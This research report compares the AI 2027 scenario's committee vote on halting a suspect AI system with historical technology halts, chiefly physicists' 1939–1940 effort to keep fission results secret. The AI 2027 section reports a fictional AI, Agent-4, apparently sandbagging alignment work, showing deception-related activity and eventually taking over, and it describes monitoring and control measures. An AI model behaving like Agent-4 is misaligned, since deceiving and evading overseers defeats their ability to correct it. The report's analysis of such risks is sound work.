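# Historical technology decisions as tests of whether a few people could slow AI at a critical moment

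## The slowdown vote in AI 2027 and the question put to history

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario forecast, a prediction written as a dated story. Forecasters who use this form describe one course of events in detail, knowing that many details will turn out wrong, so that readers can see how the large steps might follow from one another and say where they disagree. In the story, a joint committee of company leaders and government officials votes in October 2027 on whether the leading American AI company should keep using Agent-4, its most advanced system. Some of the company's researchers suspect Agent-4 of working against them, but a Chinese rival is two months behind. In one ending, the committee votes to continue and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030; in the other, it votes to slow down and people keep control.

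Small groups have faced similar decisions before. Physicists in 1939 and 1940 had to decide whether to keep quiet about nuclear fission. The scientists of the American bomb project could have stopped once Germany was no longer a rival. Advisers and officials considered whether to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and with biological weapons and multiple-warhead missiles in 1969. Biologists faced the same question about splicing DNA between organisms in 1974. Since 2023, people inside AI companies have also had to make decisions about stopping. What these people knew, feared and did is imperfect evidence about how plausible the vote in *AI 2027* is.

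In this report, a halt is any deliberate stop, including a refusal to begin. A pause is a halt meant to be temporary, with conditions or a date for resuming. A renunciation is a declared, open-ended decision to give up a technology or weapon. A strategic technology is one that governments or firms believe could shift power decisively between rivals. AI is strategic in the scenario, as were most of the technologies in the historical cases.

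### What kind of forecast it is

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario on 3 April 2025. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The team worked one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started the whole story over several times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. They first wrote the race ending, the continuation they found most plausible. They then wrote a second branch from the committee's vote, because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

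In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland explained how literally to take the result. The team tried to write what it thought most likely on the large points, such as the misalignment and the government's involvement, and then forced itself to be specific about details that nobody can predict. Lifland recalled giving the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. The exact count of the committee's vote is presumably another such detail. The idea that a mixed group of company and government people would face the question is closer to a real prediction.

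The authors explained in a November 2025 note that 2027, the year in the title, had been their single most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches human abilities across the board, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

### The race and the two-month lead

The leading company in the story is OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent; both are fictional. OpenBrain bets on automated AI research, using AI systems to design better ones, so that each generation helps produce the next one sooner. AI 2027 expresses the effect as an "AI R&D progress multiplier". With a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier includes the time that experiments take, but it covers only improvements in algorithms, which make up about half of AI progress. The rest comes from extra computing power, which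 keeps growing at its normal rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up AI progress as a whole by about five times.

OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and 25 by August. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026, but in February 2027 Chinese spies close much of the gap by stealing Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time. In August DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 and is two months behind.

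OpenBrain's two-month lead is the time a rival would need to reach its present position. In the August figures, DeepCent's research multiplier is 10, so it covers in two months what unaided researchers would cover in twenty. OpenBrain's is 25, so it covers the same ground in about 24 days. If OpenBrain stopped altogether, DeepCent would catch up in two months, and each further month would put OpenBrain another ten ordinary months of research behind. If OpenBrain slowed to DeepCent's speed, it would keep its two-month lead. This calculation assumes that DeepCent does not speed up, and it leaves out computing power, although OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's supply and DeepCent has 10. Even so, it shows that stopping and slowing are different proposals, which matters in the committee's debate.

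Some of the scenario now has a real counterpart, though the evidence is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in the scenario's first year ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this figure to about 75 per cent. Their expected dates have moved both later and earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

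A larger revision followed in November, after the evaluation group METR had studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. If that is right, AI-driven acceleration is about five months ahead of the scenario. All the forecasters on the team now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development, and they call for an industry-wide pause. Much of this rests on METR's estimate, which is imprecise; METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also carries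 a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

People inside the companies have begun to talk about the dilemma too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a blog post by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

### From the memo to the committee

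Alignment means getting an AI system to have the goals its developers intend, and a misaligned AI has different goals. Developers cannot write goals directly into a modern AI system. They train it by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and they have no reliable way to check what it has learned. OpenBrain has a document that sets out how its models should behave, but most of Agent-4's training rewards success at difficult tasks and only a small part rewards honesty. That training cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest, except on a narrow range of questions whose answers can be checked. AI 2027 guesses that such training would produce a system determined to advance AI research and keep its own influence, and that the system would treat the company's document mostly as a nuisance.

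By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. But copies of Agent-4 do better at certain alignment tasks when random noise disturbs their workings, which would make sense if the undisturbed system were doing the work badly on purpose. Tools that read the system's internal activity also keep detecting patterns related to deception and AI takeover, even when Agent-4's task involves neither. Each anomaly could be a quirk, and the tools do produce false alarms, but together the anomalies worry the alignment researchers enough to circulate an internal memo.

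The safety team then asks the company's leaders to shelve Agent-4 until the team can finish further tests. In the meantime, OpenBrain would go back to the older Agent-3 and have it design a new system that people can inspect and trust, even if that system is less capable. The leaders are interested, but they carry on with Agent-4 because the evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and they fear that a pause by OpenBrain alone would hand China the lead and "with it, control over the future".

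In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas to administration officials, executives and alignment researchers. A fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

The White House was already uneasy because the speed of AI progress kept surprising it. It now worries that the AI is misaligned, that a private company is gathering too much power, and that people are losing their jobs. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when the employees protest. Instead it expands its existing contract with the company to set up an Oversight Committee that includes several government employees and the company's leadership. AI 2027 never lists the members, but the votes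 add up to ten. That makes the committee a small decision body, meaning a group of roughly two to twenty people whose advice or vote is supposed to settle whether a technology goes forward.

In the story, the committee exists because an insider broke the company's secrecy, not because anyone had planned it as a way to slow AI. Half of the problem before it is whether the company's leaders handled the warnings properly, and the committee now includes company leaders.

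### The arguments and the vote

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, too fast for anyone to follow, and that Agent-4 may be misaligned. The entire project depends on it, including the company's cybersecurity, so they see a serious chance that AI takes over if OpenBrain keeps trusting it. Their case has some support from experiments in which the safety team deliberately built misaligned models and found that its methods could not reliably detect or correct the misalignment. The experiments do not establish that Agent-4 is misaligned, but they mean that passing the team's tests would be weak evidence that it is safe.

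Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They say the warning tools are prone to false positives, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in a secure datacentre with Agent-3 monitoring it. Above all, they feel competitive pressure, the belief that a rival will gain a serious advantage if their own side stops. They argue that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely to them.

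Both sides can see that the evidence is suggestive but incomplete, and they disagree mainly about who should bear the burden of proof while it stays that way. The researchers want the halt in order to get better evidence, so waiting for proof before halting may mean never getting it.

The claim about the lead is weaker than it sounds. OpenBrain could have continued its research with Agent-3. In August, before Agent-4, that research was already running at 25 times the ordinary speed, against 10 times for DeepCent. Giving up Agent-4 would have meant losing the newest gains and perhaps, in time, the lead, but those figures don't suggest that OpenBrain would have lost the lead immediately. The treaty is also less remote than the executives suggest, and it is unlikely in good part because the American side does not want one. Two months earlier, Chinese overtures about arms control had led nowhere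 with American diplomats, and China has just joined the public calls for a pause.

The chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise. OpenBrain will give Agent-4 additional safety training, monitor it with more sophisticated methods, and continue at almost full speed. The plan appeals to unsure members because it lets them vote to continue without appearing to ignore the warning.

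In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. In November its next system, Agent-5, is running inside the company. DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader, who fears both American power and misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a pause treaty. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop when it is winning, and the race continues.

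In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, so two members changing sides separates this ending from the race ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the different result to immense public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment, but both are also present in the race ending. No new test result accounts for the change, and AI 2027 does not say who the two members are or what changes their minds. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider the race ending more likely. The changed vote is a fair device for a story about what could happen, since it marks a point where a small difference would have had large effects, but it leaves open how often real committees in such a position swing towards stopping.

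### What the slowdown consists of

The faction that wants to race is still strong after the vote, so the committee begins by restricting Agent-4 rather than shutting it down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 had been communicating. The copies now have to write to one another in English, which weaker models can read. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it five times as much expertise as before. They put the same questions to isolated copies of Agent-4 and get contradictory answers. Given this and other evidence, the company's leadership finally agrees to shut the system down. AI 2027 adds in a footnote that most people would have needed far less evidence.

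The team then trains a replacement, Safer-1, which reasons in English that its overseers can follow. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is largely the same, but people would notice if it began to plot. It speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down. It spends October training a model less capable than the one it had in September, while DeepCent keeps improving its own, and by December the two companies' systems are about equally capable.

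To protect the American position, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, against OpenBrain's five leading American competitors. The President effectively shuts down their advanced AI projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's supply rises from 20 to 50 per cent. AI 2027 assumes that the heads of these firms bring no lawsuits and accept token payments, and that they get positions in the merged project in return. Slowing one project therefore requires ending five others with the consent of the people who run them. The committee also grows to between five and ten executives and between five and ten officials, including the President.

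In December, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a joint pause, a merged international project and an inspection agency, but agree on none of them. By January 2028 the enlarged team has a system that is transparent and, in the story, actually aligned. In February the President considers a deal with China but decides to try to win outright. In April OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Some of its researchers beg for more time to check that it is safe, but they don't get it because DeepCent is too close behind.

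The race ending reaches the same milestone in December 2027, so the slowdown that human survival depends on in this story delays superintelligence by about four months. It works because the researchers happen to solve their problem in that time.

*AI 2027* states in a note beside the vote that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. Its authors wrote it as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that starting point. They prefer slowing down to racing, but they do not endorse many of the other decisions in either branch, and they think the ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easily alignment would succeed.

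Lifland gave AXRP a further reason for caution. The team tried for a while to write an ending with a longer slowdown, one that would still turn out well if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, but had trouble making it seem realistic because the geopolitical assumptions were too hard to make. Their actual recommendation came later, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, where the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040 with what Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes as a "verified slowdown".

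### The questions to ask of each case

Comparing the committee's vote with a historical decision requires the same facts about both, beyond whether a few people voted to stop. Those people may have had no power to stop anything, or they may have given up something that nobody much wanted. Eight questions cover most of the facts that could affect the comparison.

- Did the body advise or decide? OpenBrain's safety team could only advise, and the company's leaders set its memo aside. The Oversight Committee decides, at least in October. By February the President is choosing the strategy after consulting it.

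- How strong was competitive pressure? This concerns what the members believed about their rival at the time, whether or not they were right. In the scenario they believe that DeepCent is two months behind, and it is.

- How valuable did the technology seem? A weapon of doubtful military use is easier to give up than one that generals and voters think will win a war. OpenBrain's leaders think that whoever leads in AI will control the future, which is about as high as a valuation can go.

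- Was there a substitute, that is, another capability that would do most of what the halted technology would have done? The committee has a partial one, first in Agent-3 and then in Safer-1, with less than a third of Agent-4's effect on the speed of research.

- How clear was the danger? The committee has anomalies and alarms but no proof, and experts who read them differently. It gets something close to proof only after it has voted to slow down.

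- How much time was there? A body that can deliberate for a year may commission studies and wait for tempers to cool. The scenario goes from memo to vote within about two months, while the system under discussion makes a year of progress each week.

- Did the halt hold? Agent-4 stays off. The larger effort resumes almost at once with other models, and by spring OpenBrain has built something much more powerful than the system it shut down. Whether that counts as a halt that held depends on whether one asks about the system or about the technology, and the historical cases raise the same difficulty.

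- How did the rival respond? A rival may stop too, carry on as before, or speed up. DeepCent uses the slowdown to catch up. Part of the answer usually lies in verification, the means by which one side can check that another is keeping to a halt. In the December talks engineers on both sides think they could build such means, and neither government trusts them enough to sign.

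## The attempt to keep fission research secret, 1939–1940

Physicists made the earliest attempt to hold back nuclear weapons, by trying to stop publication rather than research. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to go on studying uranium but keep their results from Germany. Fear of a rival was an argument for this halt, whereas in *AI 2027* it is the main argument against one. The pressure to keep publishing came from scientists within the group who wanted to publish before their colleagues did. Szilard's campaign failed in April 1939, but a similar scheme involving many of the same people worked in the United States from the summer of 1940.

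### The number worth hiding

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus. At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Germany, found that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron strikes it. The split releases energy, but too little from one nucleus to be useful. If it also releases neutrons, these secondary neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, in a chain reaction. Some neutrons always escape, and other atoms absorb some. If each fission releases ν neutrons and a fraction p of them cause another fission, the reaction grows only when ν × p is greater than 1. With two neutrons per fission, more than half must cause another fission, while with three and a half, about 29 per cent is enough.

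Fission was public by January 1939, and any well-equipped laboratory could repeat the experiment. The number of secondary neutrons was much harder to measure, because experimenters had to distinguish a few new neutrons from the many that had started the fissions. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart drew on the participants' papers and interviews and found that only two groups were trying to measure it in early 1939, one at Columbia University in New York and one in Paris. A government could use this number to judge whether uranium was worth an effort, and at that point the two laboratories could have kept it secret.

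### Szilard and Fermi at Columbia

Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent. Szilard had expected resistance of this kind, writing that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

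When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he wanted to reach the two people most likely to think of secondary neutrons: Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Enrico Fermi, who had just fled Fascist Italy for Columbia. But a cold kept Szilard in bed for a week or more, and by the time he recovered, Fermi had discussed the idea at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard then asked a Columbia colleague, Isidor Rabi, to tell Fermi that the idea ought to be kept secret. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Fermi thought there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked what that meant, he said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

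Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. The researchers and executives in *AI 2027* disagree about Agent-4 in much the same way. But at Columbia, an experiment could settle part of the question within weeks.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie. He later remembered telling him that nothing should be published if the experiments showed neutrons and a chain reaction looked possible. The surviving letter is much more tentative. Szilard said he was writing only because there was a remote possibility that he would send a cable in some weeks, which the letter would help to explain. He wrote that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", and that physicists in New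 York had discussed whether to stop publishing without reaching a conclusion. He asked for Joliot-Curie's opinion and any results he might get, but did not ask him to keep anything secret.

Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie as well. He mentioned that he was working on uranium, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and asked for help for another refugee, but he wrote nothing about secrecy.

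Szilard had no post at Columbia. He borrowed 2,000 dollars from an inventor friend, rented a gram of radium and got permission to work there as a guest for three months. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the secondary neutrons, and Fermi's group soon saw them with a different apparatus. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true figure is about 2.5.

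German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. The next day the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then met in Washington to decide whether the journal should print them. Szilard and Teller opposed publication. Fermi favored it, but after a long discussion he said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority, so he agreed to delay the papers indefinitely.

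This two-to-one vote held until the physicists heard about the Paris group's report, in *Nature* of 18 March, that fission releases neutrons. Fermi now thought that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons. He also argued that if the Americans kept withholding their papers, Joliot-Curie would have to agree to secrecy, because they could read his results but he could not read theirs. This argument was weaker between laboratories than it would have been between armies, since the laboratory that published would also get the credit. Fermi was unmoved, and they left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

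### The cables to Paris

While Pegram was taking time to decide, Szilard's friends organised everyone else. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee, cabled his close friend Hans Halban, one of Joliot-Curie's two main collaborators. He said that the American authors had agreed to delay their papers, and asked whether Joliot-Curie would do the same. Under the scheme he described, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. In the meantime, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

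The scheme won a good deal of support within a week. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft backed it and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, then visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could make a devastating explosion or that anyone could hide it from military experts, but he went along. Researchers at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to hold back future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through his office. Weisskopf recalled that the group knew the attempt was hopeless but felt they had to try.

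The French answer arrived around 5 April. Joliot-Curie, Halban and Lew Kowarski called the proposal very reasonable but too late, because the American press had reported the Washington group's work on neutrons in February. Szilard cabled back that this work concerned delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect that appears some seconds after fission, and that the Washington group had since promised to cooperate. He asked whether the French would now delay their papers. Joliot-Curie replied that he had studied the question and thought they should publish now.

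Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish as well. According to Szilard, he did so on a false premise. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, already knew the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was out. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy. Weart adds that Pegram did not know how many other people had agreed to the scheme. The halt at Columbia delayed the paper by Szilard and Zinn by only two weeks. In March Tate and Mitchell, the editor and the publications manager who dealt with Szilard's manuscripts, had moved it from the issue of 1 April to that of 15 April, where it appeared.

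On 22 April *Nature* printed a second French paper, which estimated the number of neutrons per fission at between three and four. The next day Szilard wrote in a *Memorandum* (1939) that he still thought the number was about two, which was closer to the truth. But the French figure made a chain reaction look comfortably possible, and scientists soon began to alert their governments. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn the authorities. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

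Weart judges that Szilard and his friends came very close to success and then failed disastrously. They needed only one more laboratory to agree, but that agreement would have had to last. The scheme deliberately left out German and Soviet physicists, who could have done the experiment themselves once they saw why it mattered. A French promise in April would have gained time, but probably not much.

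### Why Joliot-Curie refused

The February letter had made little impression in Paris. The cable it announced did not come for eight weeks, and Kowarski recalled that the French supposed the Americans had dropped the idea. Fermi's own letter gave them good reason to expect that he would publish first. When the scheme did reach them, it seemed to come from two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia department. The French might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written.

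Joliot-Curie discussed the cable at length with his colleagues, and they later recalled several objections to the pact. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. The French doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, and anyone who kept to it while others published would lose the credit. They also needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. That was a fair judgement given what anyone knew in 1939. The bomb physicists then imagined would have used tons of ordinary uranium and would not have worked. The French also did not believe that manuscripts passing around four countries could be kept out of German and Soviet hands, even if every laboratory joined.

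Joliot-Curie gave a shorter explanation in a letter to Szilard dated 19 April. He wrote that the request had greatly embarrassed him, since he was surely one of the first to understand the reasons for it. His only reasons, he wrote, were that other people were working on the question too and that the scientific and popular press had already explained what the energy of fission might lead to. He supported an agreement in principle, but thought it would work only if it included every laboratory likely to take up the subject.

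Joliot-Curie's letter doesn't mention the rivalry or the money, as one might expect, since he was writing to Szilard, whom he had turned down. Those motives probably played some part. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history by the physicist Henry Smyth, attributes the refusal to the publication of a single American paper from before the agreement. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because Szilard had cleared up the misunderstanding before Joliot-Curie sent his final answer. The objection about other laboratories is the strongest one. A laboratory that publishes a secret gives it to everyone, so one refusal was enough to make everybody else's silence pointless. This differs from a pause on building something, where a company that breaks the pause gains an advantage for itself.

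### The censorship of 1940

Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in July 1939 that he regretted the outcome, but that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up. If they did, he thought, it might still be possible to stop certain kinds of publication and set up "a sort of second line of defense". When war broke out in September, scientists in Germany, Britain and France stopped publishing on fission, but American and Soviet scientists continued.

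In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a long paper in which he calculated that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it yet. He also used the paper to put pressure on the government, which had set up a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs but had done almost nothing with it. He planned to publish unless the government asked him not to and took some action of its own. Albert Einstein pointed out in a letter, which an intermediary passed to President Roosevelt, that the paper would appear unless somebody held it up. The threat helped bring about a meeting of the committee on 27 April, and Briggs asked Szilard to delay publication. At the same meeting Szilard raised the general question of secrecy, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

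Physicists had already started withholding papers, one at a time. Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a student who worked with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, and the number was very low. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. Pegram later asked Fermi to withhold it, and this time Fermi did. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper.

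Persuading authors one by one could work only if they recognised which of their results were dangerous. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported making neptunium, the first step in the process that Turner had described. According to Weart, they had not seen the connection between their work and fission. To catch such papers, somebody who knew the whole subject had to read them before publication. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the letter's publication, and their protests helped to settle the argument over secrecy.

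Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had discussed the problem with Szilard and Eugene Wigner, had by then found a way to do this. As a member of a committee of the National Research Council, the working arm of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences, he proposed a body to control publication, in April 1940 according to Smyth and about the beginning of June according to Weart. This led to a nine-member "Reference Committee" for all subjects of possible military interest. Breit headed its uranium subcommittee, whose other members were Jesse Beams, Briggs, Pegram, Harold Urey and Wigner. When an editor had doubts about a paper, he sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to the other five and told the editor what they had decided.

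This was fully a small decision body. It had no legal power, but it worked because the editors accepted its advice. Breit made withholding papers easier for authors by telling the editors that he expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. This report counts the arrangement as a pause rather than a renunciation. No official ordered it, but Weart is not quite right to describe it as the work of physicists with no government participation, because Briggs ran both a federal laboratory and the government's uranium committee.

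Szilard was not a member. In a telephone interview (Weart 1975, *Gregory Breit*), Breit attributed this to prejudice against Szilard. He also recalled describing the subcommittee's subject as isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium.

Within weeks the arrangement covered all American fission research, and it still existed on paper in June 1945, though by then most physicists were doing war work and had little to submit. It delayed two papers on the discovery of plutonium, which were submitted to the *Physical Review* in January and March 1941 and printed after the war (APS News, 2024). Szilard was still trying to publish his uranium and carbon paper in May 1946.

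### Whether the secret sent Germany to heavy water

Fermi's carbon figure is the best-known result that the physicists withheld, because withholding it may have hindered the German project. The reactor the Germans were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The two candidates were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce. German scientists gave up on graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. Weart argued in 1976 that their measurements of carbon had misled them, that Fermi's figure could have corrected the error, and that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

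This account depends on an experiment that Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen did in January 1941, which Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, have recalculated. Bothe and Jensen put a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite from the firm Siemens and measured how far the neutrons spread. The absorption by each atom follows from

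σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of atoms in a given volume, σₛ measures how strongly each atom scatters neutrons, and L is the distance over which the neutrons die away. Bothe found L to be 36 centimetres, which gave an absorption of 9.2 millibarns, a unit of the target area that an atom presents to a neutron. He then burned some of the graphite to see how much of this came from impurities. The ash accounted for only 1.7 millibarns, leaving 7.5 for the carbon. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, had predicted 3. Bothe concluded that carbon would hardly do as a moderator, however well anyone made it.

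The modern value for pure carbon is about 3.2, so Heisenberg was nearly right. Bothe, like Fermi, had used a figure for scattering that was about a fifth too low. Bothe had also missed the boron in his sample, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Some boron escapes as gas when graphite burns, so that part was missing from the ash. Chemists did not fully understand this until the 1950s.

Park and colleagues nevertheless think Bothe was right about the graphite he had. With the errors corrected, the Siemens graphite has an absorption cross-section of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 to 5.5 for the graphites Fermi's group tested. Heating graphite to very high temperatures drives off many impurities but not boron, so manufacturers have to start with low-boron coke. The Americans had an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Siemens had used imported American coke until the supply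 stopped in January 1940, and then turned increasingly to coke made from coal.

The Germans also found the boron themselves. A few months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen measured about seven parts per million in the Siemens graphite. Hanle reported this within the German project, though Bothe apparently never heard of it directly. Park and colleagues conclude that giving up graphite was a reasonable response to poor materials and wartime priorities. Some evidence points the other way. A Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect that he was thinking of hotter furnaces, which would not have removed the boron. A small quantity would also not have been enough for a reactor, which needs tons of graphite.

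Fermi's figure would have shown the Germans, some months before Hanle did, that the trouble lay in their graphite rather than in carbon, but it would not have given them better coke. The secret probably deprived them of a useful clue, though Weart's larger claim is hard to sustain after this work. Secrecy also kept the clue from friendly scientists. Halban and Kowarski were still committed to heavy water when they escaped to England as France fell, and the British followed their lead and thought carbon an unlikely choice.

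Katja Grace reached a similar view of the campaign as a whole in a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", but this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Expected effect is also the right standard for judging Pegram's request to Fermi. Nobody in the spring of 1940 could have known whether this figure would matter, and withholding it only delayed the credit Fermi received.

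### What a Soviet physicist read into the silence

The disappearance of nuclear research from journals could itself reveal a weapons program. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, got hold of recent foreign journals and noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. According to *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography from Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one. Flerov was well placed to notice because he had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, without being struck by a neutron. The Soviet physicist Igor Golovin later said that the complete lack of an American response to this discovery had helped convince his colleagues that the Americans were building a bomb. JF Ptak Science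 Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes his remark from a book by the American physicist Herbert York.

The censorship itself was public. During the war, TIME reported that American scientific journals had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out monthly instead of twice a month.

Flerov's letter was probably not decisive. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's change of mind to intelligence reports of large British and American efforts, which began to arrive soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. The army released Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed his suspicion. Soviet scientists also did not need the silence to think of a bomb. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* had already proposed military work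 on atomic energy, relying largely on research published abroad.

German physicists could have drawn the same conclusion from the same journals, but they seem not to have done so. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (Restricted Data, 2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein examines what they said in British internment when they heard about Hiroshima. He notes that Walther Gerlach, who had an administrative role in the German project and might have expected to see any intelligence, was apparently surprised at how little the Germans had known of the American preparations. So the silence revealed the secret only to someone who already suspected what it might mean.

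### What had changed by 1940

The war made the most difference. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit while German troops were pursuing what was left of the French army. He said that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but that he now felt "essentially on a war basis". Unwillingness had not been the main problem in 1939, though, since most of the British and American physicists whom Szilard's friends approached had agreed in peacetime. The war also stopped the French physicists who had refused from publishing. They stopped in September 1939, and by the summer of 1940 France had fallen. Apart from Soviet scientists, whom nobody asked, Breit therefore needed the cooperation only of American editors.

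Those editors gave him a means of control that Szilard never had. Under the 1939 scheme, each author decided whether to ask for a delay, and the journals were expected to agree. Blackett and Cockcroft had predicted that *Nature* would cooperate, but two weeks later it printed the decisive French paper because the French wanted it printed. If *Nature* had refused, they could have turned to a French journal. In 1940 an American physicist with a paper on uranium had few other places to send it, and someone who understood its importance would read it even if the author didn't understand it.

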